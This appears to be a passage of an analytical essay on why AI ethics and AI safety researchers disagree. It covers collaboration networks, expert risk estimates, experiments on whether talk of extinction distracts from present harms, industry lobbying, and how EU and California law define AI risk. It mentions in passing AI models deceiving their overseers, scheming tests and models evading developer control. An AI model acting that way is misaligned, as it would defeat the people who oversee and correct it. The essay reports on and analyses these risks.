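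Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the communities depends on very few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same authors, so most of this dependence has nothing to do with the divide. The distance between researchers is better evidence of separation, and it shows a real but modest gap. Only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other in five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5 per cent in the shuffled network.

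A lack of joint papers doesn't by itself show why two people haven't worked together. They may disagree about extinction, or one may be a lawyer and the other may train neural networks.

### Whether writers define "risk"

Finding out what researchers mean by "risk" requires looking at their definitions rather than their topics. A researcher who spends a whole career on biased hiring software can use the word exactly as a nuclear engineer does, and one who studies only extinction can use it loosely.

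Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and classifications. They report that people use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. This is direct evidence of verbal confusion about AI risk, but the confusion needn't be between ethics and safety researchers, since two safety researchers can easily mean different things by "misuse".

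The literature review *AI Risk: Structuring the Debate* searched for publications that discuss what an AI risk is. *Supplementary Materials (AI Risk: Structuring the Debate)* lists the 81 that qualified. The reviewers excluded texts that described AI's dangers without saying anything about the meaning of risk, explaining that including them would have required far-reaching assumptions about what the writers meant.

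That is a sensible precaution, and it also applies to inferring definitions from the topics of 3,555 papers. The people who discuss the meaning of "risk" often seem not to be the ones arguing about present harms and catastrophic risk. Going by the titles, a dozen of the 81 publications are about the European Union's AI Act, and many others are about risk management in companies and public bodies. Only a handful come from FAccT or AIES, and only a few deal with catastrophes caused by advanced AI.

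People who never define a word can use it in different senses for years without noticing. So the evidence from publications is compatible with a verbal dispute between the communities, but it doesn't show that there is one.

### An attempt to argue it out

An experiment in April and May 2023 tested whether people who disagree about the danger of AI could persuade each other. Half of the 22 participants were sceptical about the danger and half were concerned. The median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 20 per cent. They exchanged arguments for weeks, but neither group changed its views much.

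The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers ought to change people's minds. They expected one of the best of these to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point, so the next few years of evidence would probably not settle the disagreement. The two groups differed much more about the longer run, where there is little to check a forecast against.

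The two groups were much closer on a broader question. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years, and added a major fall in population and very low well-being to the list of bad outcomes, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. Much of the dispute was evidently about when and how badly AI might harm humanity, not whether it could.

*Why They Disagree* compares its own results with this experiment's and attributes the participants' disagreement to different causal models and forecasts rather than a moral conflict. But most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters with good track records, so their doubts may have little in common with those of an ethics researcher who thinks the whole subject helps AI companies avoid regulation.

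### What a panel of experts expects

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put present and catastrophic harms on the same scale. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. One purpose of the method is to remove disagreements that arise only because people have misunderstood a definition, which Ana and Ben's table also helps to do.

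If nobody took extra precautions, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm. The average estimate was 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, and 16.6 per cent for a race in which developers release unsafe systems. The panel thought five risks would stay above 10 per cent even with practical precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental damage, and inequality and unemployment. Ethics researchers have been writing about the last three for years, so a list of possible catastrophes can include their concerns as well as the safety community's.

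These results depend heavily on what counts as catastrophic. A harm qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy or privacy. At $8 million per life, the American figure mentioned earlier, a million deaths equal $8 trillion, 80 times the financial threshold. One expert may have imagined a stock market crash and another a pandemic, and both could fit the definition. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have pictured different harms.

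The definition also makes it hard to compare the panel with earlier forecasts. Saeri and colleagues mention a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent, although AI specialists and generalist forecasters gave very different estimates. That figure is compatible with the panel's 21.5 per cent because losing $100 billion is far less severe than extinction. Journalists could still present the two figures as proof that experts had become seven times as worried.

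Rating risks separately may also have produced answers that don't fit together. Suppose that 18 risks have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the other six have a 5 per cent chance, and all are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe within five years is then:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ = 0.89, or 89 per cent

The risks aren't independent. A bioweapon designed with AI, for instance, would fit under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and such overlaps would lower the total. The panel wasn't shown the sum, so we don't know how many members would have accepted a figure close to 89 per cent.

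One of the 24 risks, the welfare of AI systems themselves, did not fit any of the scale's ten areas of harm. The researchers told participants to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question rather than a view of how much the issue mattered.

Ethics researchers seem to have taken part in this study. The people it credits include Aleksandra Korolova, who has studied discrimination in online advertising, and Alexander Meinke, who tests AI models for scheming. But the main results combine everyone's answers, and an average can't show whether two groups disagree. If half the panel had said 0 per cent and the other half 43 per cent, the average would still have been 21.5 per cent.

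### Where podcast guests part ways

*Why They Disagree* examines the reasoning behind people's views on AI, which probability estimates alone don't show. It uses interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. Several language models working together identified 1,943 conclusions that guests drew about AI, along with the premises behind each. They sorted the premises into five types: present facts, forecasts, cause and effect, definitions and values. The models also supplied premises that an argument depended on but the guest hadn't stated.

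The models then compared arguments in pairs, one from an optimist and one from a pessimist on the same topic, even if the two guests had never met. When the arguments made incompatible claims, the models checked whether that conflict would disappear if the speakers resolved a different one. If it wouldn't, the conflict counted as a root of the disagreement.

For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks people exaggerate the danger, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligent system is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and their disagreement has little to do with values. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and expects good AI systems to protect people from bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves, and points out that people can't try again after extinction.

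Averaged over all the conflicting pairs, the roots were as follows:

| Root of the disagreement | Debate about extinction | Debate about jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Definitions (the remainder) | About 4% | Less than 1% |

The first three rows are all factual in the broad sense that one side could be wrong about the world. Together they account for about 85 per cent of the roots in the debate about extinction. Values made up a larger share of the premises in that debate (16.6 per cent) than of the roots, so the guests mentioned values more than they disagreed about them.

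Other topics produced a different pattern. In arguments about whether AI companions are good for people, values accounted for about a third of the differences. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest a chatbot entrepreneur's evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness, but he denied that their company was as good as that of humans. The debate about jobs was mostly about forecasts, but sometimes about fairness. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but disagree about whether the gains will spread and what society owes people who lose out if the change is good on average. The latter question is much closer to the concerns of AI ethics than anything that divides LeCun from Yampolskiy.

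This is the best evidence so far that arguments about extinction are mainly factual, but it is much weaker evidence about the conflict between ethics and safety researchers. The study sorts guests by how optimistic they are, but a critic of AI companies may be pessimistic about almost everything except extinction. It also compares arguments only within a topic. Ethan Mollick's complaint that extinction takes attention away from jobs is about the relative importance of two topics, so this method could not be used to compare it with the opposite ranking.

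The method could also overlook verbal disputes. Before identifying the root of each disagreement, the models discarded pairs of guests whose conclusions didn't really conflict, which removed 18 per cent of the optimist–pessimist pairs on extinction and 74 per cent on relationships. Some of those guests were probably making different points. But others may have seemed to conflict because they used the same word in different senses, so the 4 per cent figure for definitions leaves out some of the most likely cases.

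Unstated premises are a further difficulty. Guests left about 40 per cent of their definitions and 42.5 per cent of their value judgements unspoken, and the models filled these in by assuming each speaker was arguing coherently. Two human reviewers examined 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had no reservations about 196. Even so, a model that has to infer what someone means by "existential risk" will probably use the usual definition, and if it does so for both speakers, the analysis will miss any difference in what they mean.

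### Whether everything depends on extinction being a real danger

Häggström reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by argument alone. He thinks the core issue is whether AI poses an existential risk. If the risk is "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", as the ethics researcher Meredith Whittaker put it, money and attention should go elsewhere, but if it is real, AI safety is essential and attempts to silence its supporters are misguided.

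He thinks it is real, and he defends the claim that critics most often call science fiction, that machines could be far more capable than people. He argues that evolution produced human intelligence through crude trial and error, and that it would be bizarre if this had happened to find the best possible design. He adds that someone in 1920 would also have called a moon landing in 1969 science fiction.

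Human-IST (2026), summarizing the review by Bareis and colleagues, objects that many papers on existential risk assume a functionalist theory of mind, which defines mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of. Häggström's argument does treat intelligence as a kind of information processing, but it doesn't require machines to have minds, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so whether or not they had mental states.

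The weakest part of the essay is its explanation of why ethics researchers disagree. Häggström says they rarely give reasons, and that the reasons they do give tend not to withstand scrutiny, so he looks for psychological causes. He suggests that they may have joked about the *Terminator* films so often that they have come to believe their own jokes, or that people who see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may find it hard to understand a danger that would kill everyone alike. He also suggests that safety researchers may have talked so much about the distant future that the danger no longer sounds urgent.

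He admits that this is speculation, and the weak counterargument he presents as typical comes from a debate he took part in. Critics have given reasons for their views. Richards and colleagues pointed to AI's dependence on human supply chains, and Narayanan and Kapoor to the unreliability of the forecasts. These arguments have weaknesses, but they should be judged on their merits. A sceptic could just as easily attribute safety researchers' beliefs to their funding or the fiction they read, and would learn nothing about AI.

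A better objection to the diagnosis is that the word "real" is too broad. Ana puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 100,000 and Ben puts it at 1 in 20, but neither thinks the danger is imaginary. Whether a real danger deserves most of the money depends partly on facts, such as how likely it is and whether research would help, and partly on how much weight people give to those who are already suffering, which is a value judgment.

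People who agree that the danger of extinction is negligible can also want opposite things. Häggström describes a public debate in June 2023 in which LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that AI is not an existential threat, while Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it is. He counts LeCun among the accelerationists, who fear that regulation will slow AI down, and Mitchell among the ethics researchers, who generally want companies to be held accountable for the harm they do.

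Some objections to AI safety would remain even if nobody expected a catastrophe. According to Häggström, Torres believes that many safety researchers will join the race to build superintelligence as soon as they think they can control it, and that nothing good can come of this because the project is inherently Western and colonial. Proof that the system would be perfectly obedient would not answer this objection, and might strengthen it, since Torres would presumably be concerned about who controlled the system.

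*Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) defends a more limited version of the factual diagnosis. The paper distinguishes three aims that people call alignment: making AI reliably do what its developers want, keeping it from creating or worsening harmful social trends, and preventing it from taking over. These aims can conflict. For example, someone worried about misinformation wants models that invent fewer facts, but someone worried about a takeover may object that a model with a more accurate picture of the world is also better at deceiving its overseers.

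Jha and colleagues recommend giving the three aims different names, which would prevent some confusion but wouldn't tell a laboratory whether to train the more accurate model. They trace such conflicts partly to values and partly to different ideas of where the danger lies. They are more definite that the disagreement about takeover is one of fact. They argue that almost nobody wants a takeover, so researchers who put another kind of alignment first must do so because they find a takeover implausible.

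Even if almost everyone wants to avoid an AI takeover, researchers who work on other problems don't necessarily think one is unlikely. An astronomer who thinks an asteroid could hit the Earth may still study distant galaxies, because she believes that enough people are already watching for asteroids or that she would be no good at it. Similarly, an ethics researcher might think a takeover quite possible and still work on hiring software, because she doubts that any research could prevent a takeover or thinks the rejected applicants have a stronger claim on her help.

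Not everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad. Häggström relays a report from the AI researcher Andrew Critch that a small proportion of AI professionals think the world is so unfair that it would be "more fair" if AI killed everyone. The disagreement with these people is certainly not about probabilities.

Jha and colleagues also mention a difference of method, somewhere between facts and values. Safety researchers have to speculate because the systems they fear don't exist yet. Many ethics researchers consider this a fault, although their own work on the social effects of deployed systems also goes beyond what they can measure directly. As a result, a reader who considers an argument about AI takeover weak evidence will give the danger a low probability, while a reader who considers the same argument no evidence at all may refuse to give one.

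The simplest way to test whether the disagreement is factual would be to ask people who publish at FAccT how likely they think an AI takeover is, and what they would work on if they came to share a safety researcher's estimate. None of these studies did that. The evidence for a factual dispute is therefore stronger for people who like to debate extinction than for people who prefer to discuss other topics.

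## Competition for attention and authority

An AI ethics researcher who has no opinion about the probability of an AI takeover can still object to how much attention takeovers get. Häggström cites the complaint that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". He expected the AI ethics and AI safety communities to accuse each other of this equally, but found that nearly all the calls for the other side to step back came from AI ethics. This imbalance doesn't show who is right, because the side that gets less attention has more reason to complain.

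### The distraction argument

The complaint rests on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Journalists, funders and lawmakers have limited attention and money for the dangers of AI.
2. Talk of extinction draws on the same supply as talk of present harms.
3. More talk of extinction therefore leaves present harms neglected.

The conclusion follows only if the supply of attention is fixed. Häggström contrasts this with a supply that grows. Alarm about extinction might make people take all of AI's effects on society more seriously, and some of the extra attention might reach AI ethics.

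Present harms can get a smaller share of coverage without getting less coverage, if the total grows. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 60 of them about present harms, and an open letter about extinction cuts that share to 40 per cent. If the total stays at 100, present harms lose 20 articles. If it rises to 150, they still get 60, and if it rises further, they get more than before.

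Comparing coverage before and after the letter can't show whether the letter increased coverage of present harms. Suppose the total rises to 200 articles, and the number on present harms rises from 60 to 80. If a popular new chatbot would have raised the total to 200 anyway, present harms would have had 120 of those articles without the letter, so the letter reduced their coverage by 40.

Erich Grunewald made the first attempt to check the argument in 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grunewald found interest in AI ethics, measured partly by Google searches, had held steady or grown, and that ethics organisations were still receiving grants. These findings make a collapse of AI ethics very unlikely. But ChatGPT had recently made people curious about everything to do with AI, so the findings don't show whether interest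 in ethics would have grown more without the attention to existential risk. In an experiment the same year, Friedrich found that people who had first thought about AI safety showed more support for tackling problems in AI ethics. An experiment can make the comparison that Grunewald's data couldn't, but this one had only 82 participants.

### Three experiments with headlines

Political scientists have since run much larger experiments, with 10,800 participants in total (Hoes and Gilardi 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

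Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Compared with the control group, those who read about extinction changed their ratings as follows. Asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests:

| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
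|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | — | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | — | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance (the corrected p-value was 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05). Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study partly to check whether earlier results would hold up, and the fall did not appear again. The published figures for the third study imply a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large fall is unlikely but a very small one is possible. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

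The post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because participants didn't have to choose between the risks. They could rate both discrimination and extinction nine out of ten, whereas senators have limited time for hearings. The experiments also measured opinions straight after people had read five headlines, but critics worry about the effect of years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention still open.

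### Grants, staff and lawmakers' time

Budgets and diaries would provide better evidence. For example, a researcher could compare foundations that began funding work on extinction risk with similar ones that didn't, and see whether the first group's grants for work on discrimination fell. The available evidence is much more anecdotal.

Some of the evidence fits the idea that the two concerns draw on a fixed pool of resources. In 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wrote in *Science* that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harms from current systems. (The Social Science Research Council reprints the opening of their article in *AI safety on whose terms?*) But a company may cut one team and expand another for unrelated reasons, and nobody has shown that the money for safety research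 came from the trust and safety teams.

Lawmakers seem to have resisted distraction better. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 the governor of California signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept there may be some trade-offs. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter, but the governor's decisions are a matter of public record.

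Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reports that debates about national security and infrastructure eclipsed long-running fights over privacy and social media in Washington. The White House's wish to see American AI companies succeed also drowned out talk of how to regulate the most advanced developers. This supports the premise that attention is limited but casts doubt on the idea that talk of extinction uses it up, since ethics and safety researchers both lost to people who wanted faster development.

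Talk of extinction could also reduce the total attention given to AI risk. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, warns that it can make practical lawmakers wary of anything that sounds like science fiction, and that it sidelines engineers who are fixing today's unreliable systems. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Safety campaigners therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms, but Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts that many of them have feared this would push extinction out of legislation. Their fear is the distraction argument in reverse, and it needs the same kind of evidence.

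### Policies that help one cause and hurt the other

Even if attention were unlimited, the two causes would still conflict over some policies. Suppose a government allows only three companies to train the most powerful AI models. Ben, the foundation's assessor who worries about extinction, likes this because three companies can agree not to race each other more easily than thirty can. Ana objects that the three companies would control prices, working conditions and much of what people read. The talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* describes a similar choice between "extreme concentration of power" and something "a little bit like anarchy".

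The government could let the three companies operate under strict regulation, which would meet part of Ana's objection. But companies with that much power might be hard to regulate, and Ana and Ben could reasonably disagree about whether to take the chance.

Swoboda and colleagues give a smaller example. Someone worried about bias may want developers to spend time removing prejudice from training data, while someone worried about an AI takeover may think this does nothing to prevent one. Here, the developers' time is fixed until the company hires more people.

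### Who gets to define the risk

The two communities compete for authority as well as attention. If a foundation defines "AI risk" as loss of control, its trustees will mostly ask computer scientists for advice. If they define it as damage to people's rights, they will also call lawyers, sociologists and the people affected. A definition can therefore give one group authority before anybody has examined the evidence.

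Lazar and Nelson objected that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate for answering critical questions. They argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. In their view, safety includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy.

In an interview for Albergotti's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024), the safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that bias researchers were broadening every term for work on preventing extinction "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". Nelson replied that the broad meaning of "AI safety" was the older one and that the British government had tried to narrow it. Neither account of the term's history shows which meaning would be more useful now.

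Albergotti sides with the narrower meaning and asks readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and cut carbon emissions. The warning about overloaded agencies is fair, but the workplace agency can ignore discrimination because another US agency handles it. Likewise, a narrow AI safety office does no harm to Ana's cause if someone else has the staff and powers to deal with biased hiring tools, but if nobody does, which victims get help may depend on the choice of name.

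In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued more generally that culture determines which hazards a society singles out, and that complaints about a hazard also defend or attack a form of social organisation. The New York Review of Books explains that, in their theory, a protest group needs a cause that helps hold it together. Such groups form on the "border" of society and are alarmed, while the powerful institutions at the "center" are complacent. *Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review of this tradition, adds that political arguments about risk are also about trust, consent and who is liable.

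This applies easily to both AI communities. Ethics researchers tend to choose harms for which they can hold an organisation responsible, and many safety researchers choose a danger that calls for their technical skills. The contrast between border and center fits less well, because it implies that powerful institutions will be complacent, yet the heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 extinction statement.

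The theory also cannot show that a danger is imaginary. Asbestos, one of the hazards *Risk and Culture* discusses, causes cancer whatever social reasons campaigners may have had for choosing it over other dangers.

According to *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), states and companies also compete over definitions. Dong writes that the United States stresses existential risks from the most advanced models, which makes its own companies essential partners in controlling them, while Europe stresses ethics, where it has regulatory expertise. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. The claim about the United States fits badly with Axios's 2025 finding that Washington was much more interested in helping its companies win. Dong also suggests that computer scientists, philosophers and economists each prefer the risks that make their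 own profession valuable. This seems more plausible, but it is hard to test because people also choose a profession for the problems they already care about.

### Whether companies promote fear of extinction

Some critics go further and suspect AI companies of spreading fears they don't believe. In 2026, Gebru and Ball both accused the industry of using such fears to its own advantage. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) separates three versions of the charge. Companies might want to make their products look powerful, to distract people from problems such as plagiarism, or to persuade governments that only a few large firms can be trusted with AI.

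Alexander calls all three "clearly false". He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He adds that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Others have given up fortunes to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left.

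This is strong evidence that much of the fear is sincere, but sincere fear can still be useful to companies. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) argues that warnings of extinction help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, because investors want to own the most powerful technology in history. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes a similar case and adds that the fantasy of extinction hides the damage AI is already doing.

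Serazio's own research gives some reason for doubt. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. In advertising to customers, companies seem to present AI as a helpful assistant. Frightening talk might still attract investors, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings raise investment.

Companies also have a financial reason to play down danger, as tobacco and energy firms did for decades. *Sociotechnical AI safety* describes a hypothetical developer who can earn a billion dollars from a system with a one in a million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people at risk, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. At the American figure of $8 million per life, that is an expected loss of $64 billion, but the developer's own share is only $8. A developer who cared only about money would release the system and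 keep quiet about the danger.

Election spending is evidence of what the AI industry wants from governments. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors had given to political groups before the American midterm elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z as trying to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who propose them.

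Their best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found the two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. About 42 per cent of that, $21.3 million, went on supporting or opposing Bores. He lost, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which is roughly what the growing-pool model predicts.

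This spending counts against the idea that the industry as a whole is using fear to obtain regulation. It better fits the charge that some company leaders warn of catastrophe in public while they or their investors pay to defeat people who would regulate them. But AI companies don't all want the same thing. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the second network, Public First, welcomed the defeat of most Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed in November as "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

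Even critics who believe the warnings may not want the people who issue them to decide how to respond. Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but objected that the industry would be policing itself and that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow down. A rule that slowed every company equally could benefit the one in the lead, even if its chief executive's fears were sincere.

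## How laws and public bodies define AI risk

Researchers can argue about "AI risk" for years without agreeing on a meaning, but a company has to know whether a law applies to it. Lawmakers have therefore had to write definitions, and each one covers some harms and leaves out others. Three invented cases bring out the differences:

- Hiring: an AI system wrongly rejects two million job applicants from one ethnic group.
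- Chatbot: 60 people die in 60 separate incidents linked to the same chatbot.
- Attack: 60 people die in a single attack that the killers prepared with help from an AI model.

The chatbot and the attack kill the same number of people, but the legal definitions treat them quite differently.

### Risk and systemic risk in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest definition. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which defines the Act's terms, describes risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. This is close to the engineers' expected harm, although the Act doesn't require anyone to multiply the two. The definition sets no minimum number of victims, and the article doesn't define harm, so all three cases seem to fit.

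A company's duties depend on narrower categories. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Act bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems and imposes no mandatory requirements on minimal-risk ones. Software that filters job applications is on the high-risk list, so the hiring case falls under some of the Act's strictest rules. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed those rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Until then, the rejected applicants have to rely on data protection law and older laws against discrimination.

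General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products, have separate rules. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". A risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
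3. It can spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from one model to the hundreds of products that use it.

Discrimination by a widely used model could easily meet the second and third conditions. The first is harder to meet, because much simpler software also discriminates.

The Act's definition of a "serious incident" has no such condition. One death is enough, and so is a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, whether the AI system leads to it directly or indirectly. All three cases would probably qualify, and the chatbot case would count as 60 incidents. But the definition covers only harm that has already happened, so a developer may have to report discrimination without having had any clear duty to look for it beforehand.

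### The dispute over the EU's compulsory list

Whether developers should have that duty became a public argument when experts whom the European Commission had appointed wrote a code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. In its chapter on safety and security, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list four risks that every developer of a model with systemic risk must assess if it signs:

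- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that the model makes easier or more damaging
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

Discrimination is no longer on the compulsory list. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to an optional one, as Tech Policy Press reported at the time.

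The code requires a developer to test its model for each systemic risk it identifies, set criteria for how much of that risk it will accept, and add safeguards if the model fails those criteria. In most cases, outside evaluators have to test the model too. If the developer doesn't identify discrimination as a systemic risk, the code requires none of this for discrimination.

The compulsory list also partly reverses the order of priority that Richards and colleagues recommended. It includes loss of control, whose probability nobody can estimate from a historical record, and omits discrimination, which is well documented. Samwald and his co-chairs appeal to the precautionary principle, which they consider especially important when scientists lack the data for a complete assessment. That is a good reason to include loss of control, but no reason to leave out discrimination.

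Another reason, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, was that the drafters thought the companies that build applications should be responsible when those applications violate rights, because general-purpose models have too many uses for their developers to know about them all. The drafters also considered such risks "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including those on data protection and online platforms.

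In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, found gaps in each of those other laws. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished systems and not to the models inside them, and a product can use a very powerful model without counting as high-risk. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act covers only companies that regulators have designated as gatekeepers, and doesn't require them to assess effects on rights. Authorities decide case by case whether data protection law applies to a particular model.

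CDT also questioned whether downstream companies could find and correct a model's biases, as the draft would require. They would get little information about the data behind the model. This objection is strong for a small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model. The firm can test how the tool treats different groups of applicants, but it may be unable to retrain the model if it finds bias.

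Some of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act also argued from its wording. They accused the drafters of confusing two questions: which models are powerful enough to need strict rules, and which risks their developers then have to assess. The text only partly supports them, because the definition of systemic risk itself requires that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities. But the definition also names fundamental rights, and Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*, a copy of a passage from the Act's preamble, includes "discriminatory content" among its examples.

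CDT also had an answer to the first condition, citing research in which larger language models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If bias grows with a model's capabilities, some of it may be specific to the most advanced models. One dialect is a narrow basis for a general rule, but the finding shows that nobody can exclude discrimination by definition and that models have to be tested for it.

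The final code, published in July 2025, is a compromise. Besides the four compulsory risks, developers must list other risks that might be systemic, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, public mental health and the environment. They then decide which of these meet the Act's conditions. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. The human rights group WITNESS also welcomed the result. Developers can still consider discrimination and conclude that it isn't a systemic risk, but they must always treat loss of control as one.

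### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It concerns "catastrophic risk", and its definition is much narrower than anything in the AI Act. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results:

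- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or acts without it in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
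- evades the control of its developer or user

The law excludes harm from lawful federal government activity and from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

The two thresholds are roughly the same size. At the American figure of $8 million per life, 51 deaths come to $408 million, less than half of $1 billion. But other people use "catastrophic" for far larger harms. The expert panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed used a threshold of more than a million deaths, about 20,000 times California's. A Californian official therefore can't use the panel's estimates to judge how likely a catastrophe is as SB 53 defines it.

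The single-incident condition matters more than the exact number. A model could contribute to a thousand separate incidents that each killed 50 people, or 50,000 deaths in total, without ever crossing the threshold. A regulator who gives extra weight to large accidents still counts small ones. This definition excludes an incident with 50 deaths and little property damage, though one more death could make it count in full.

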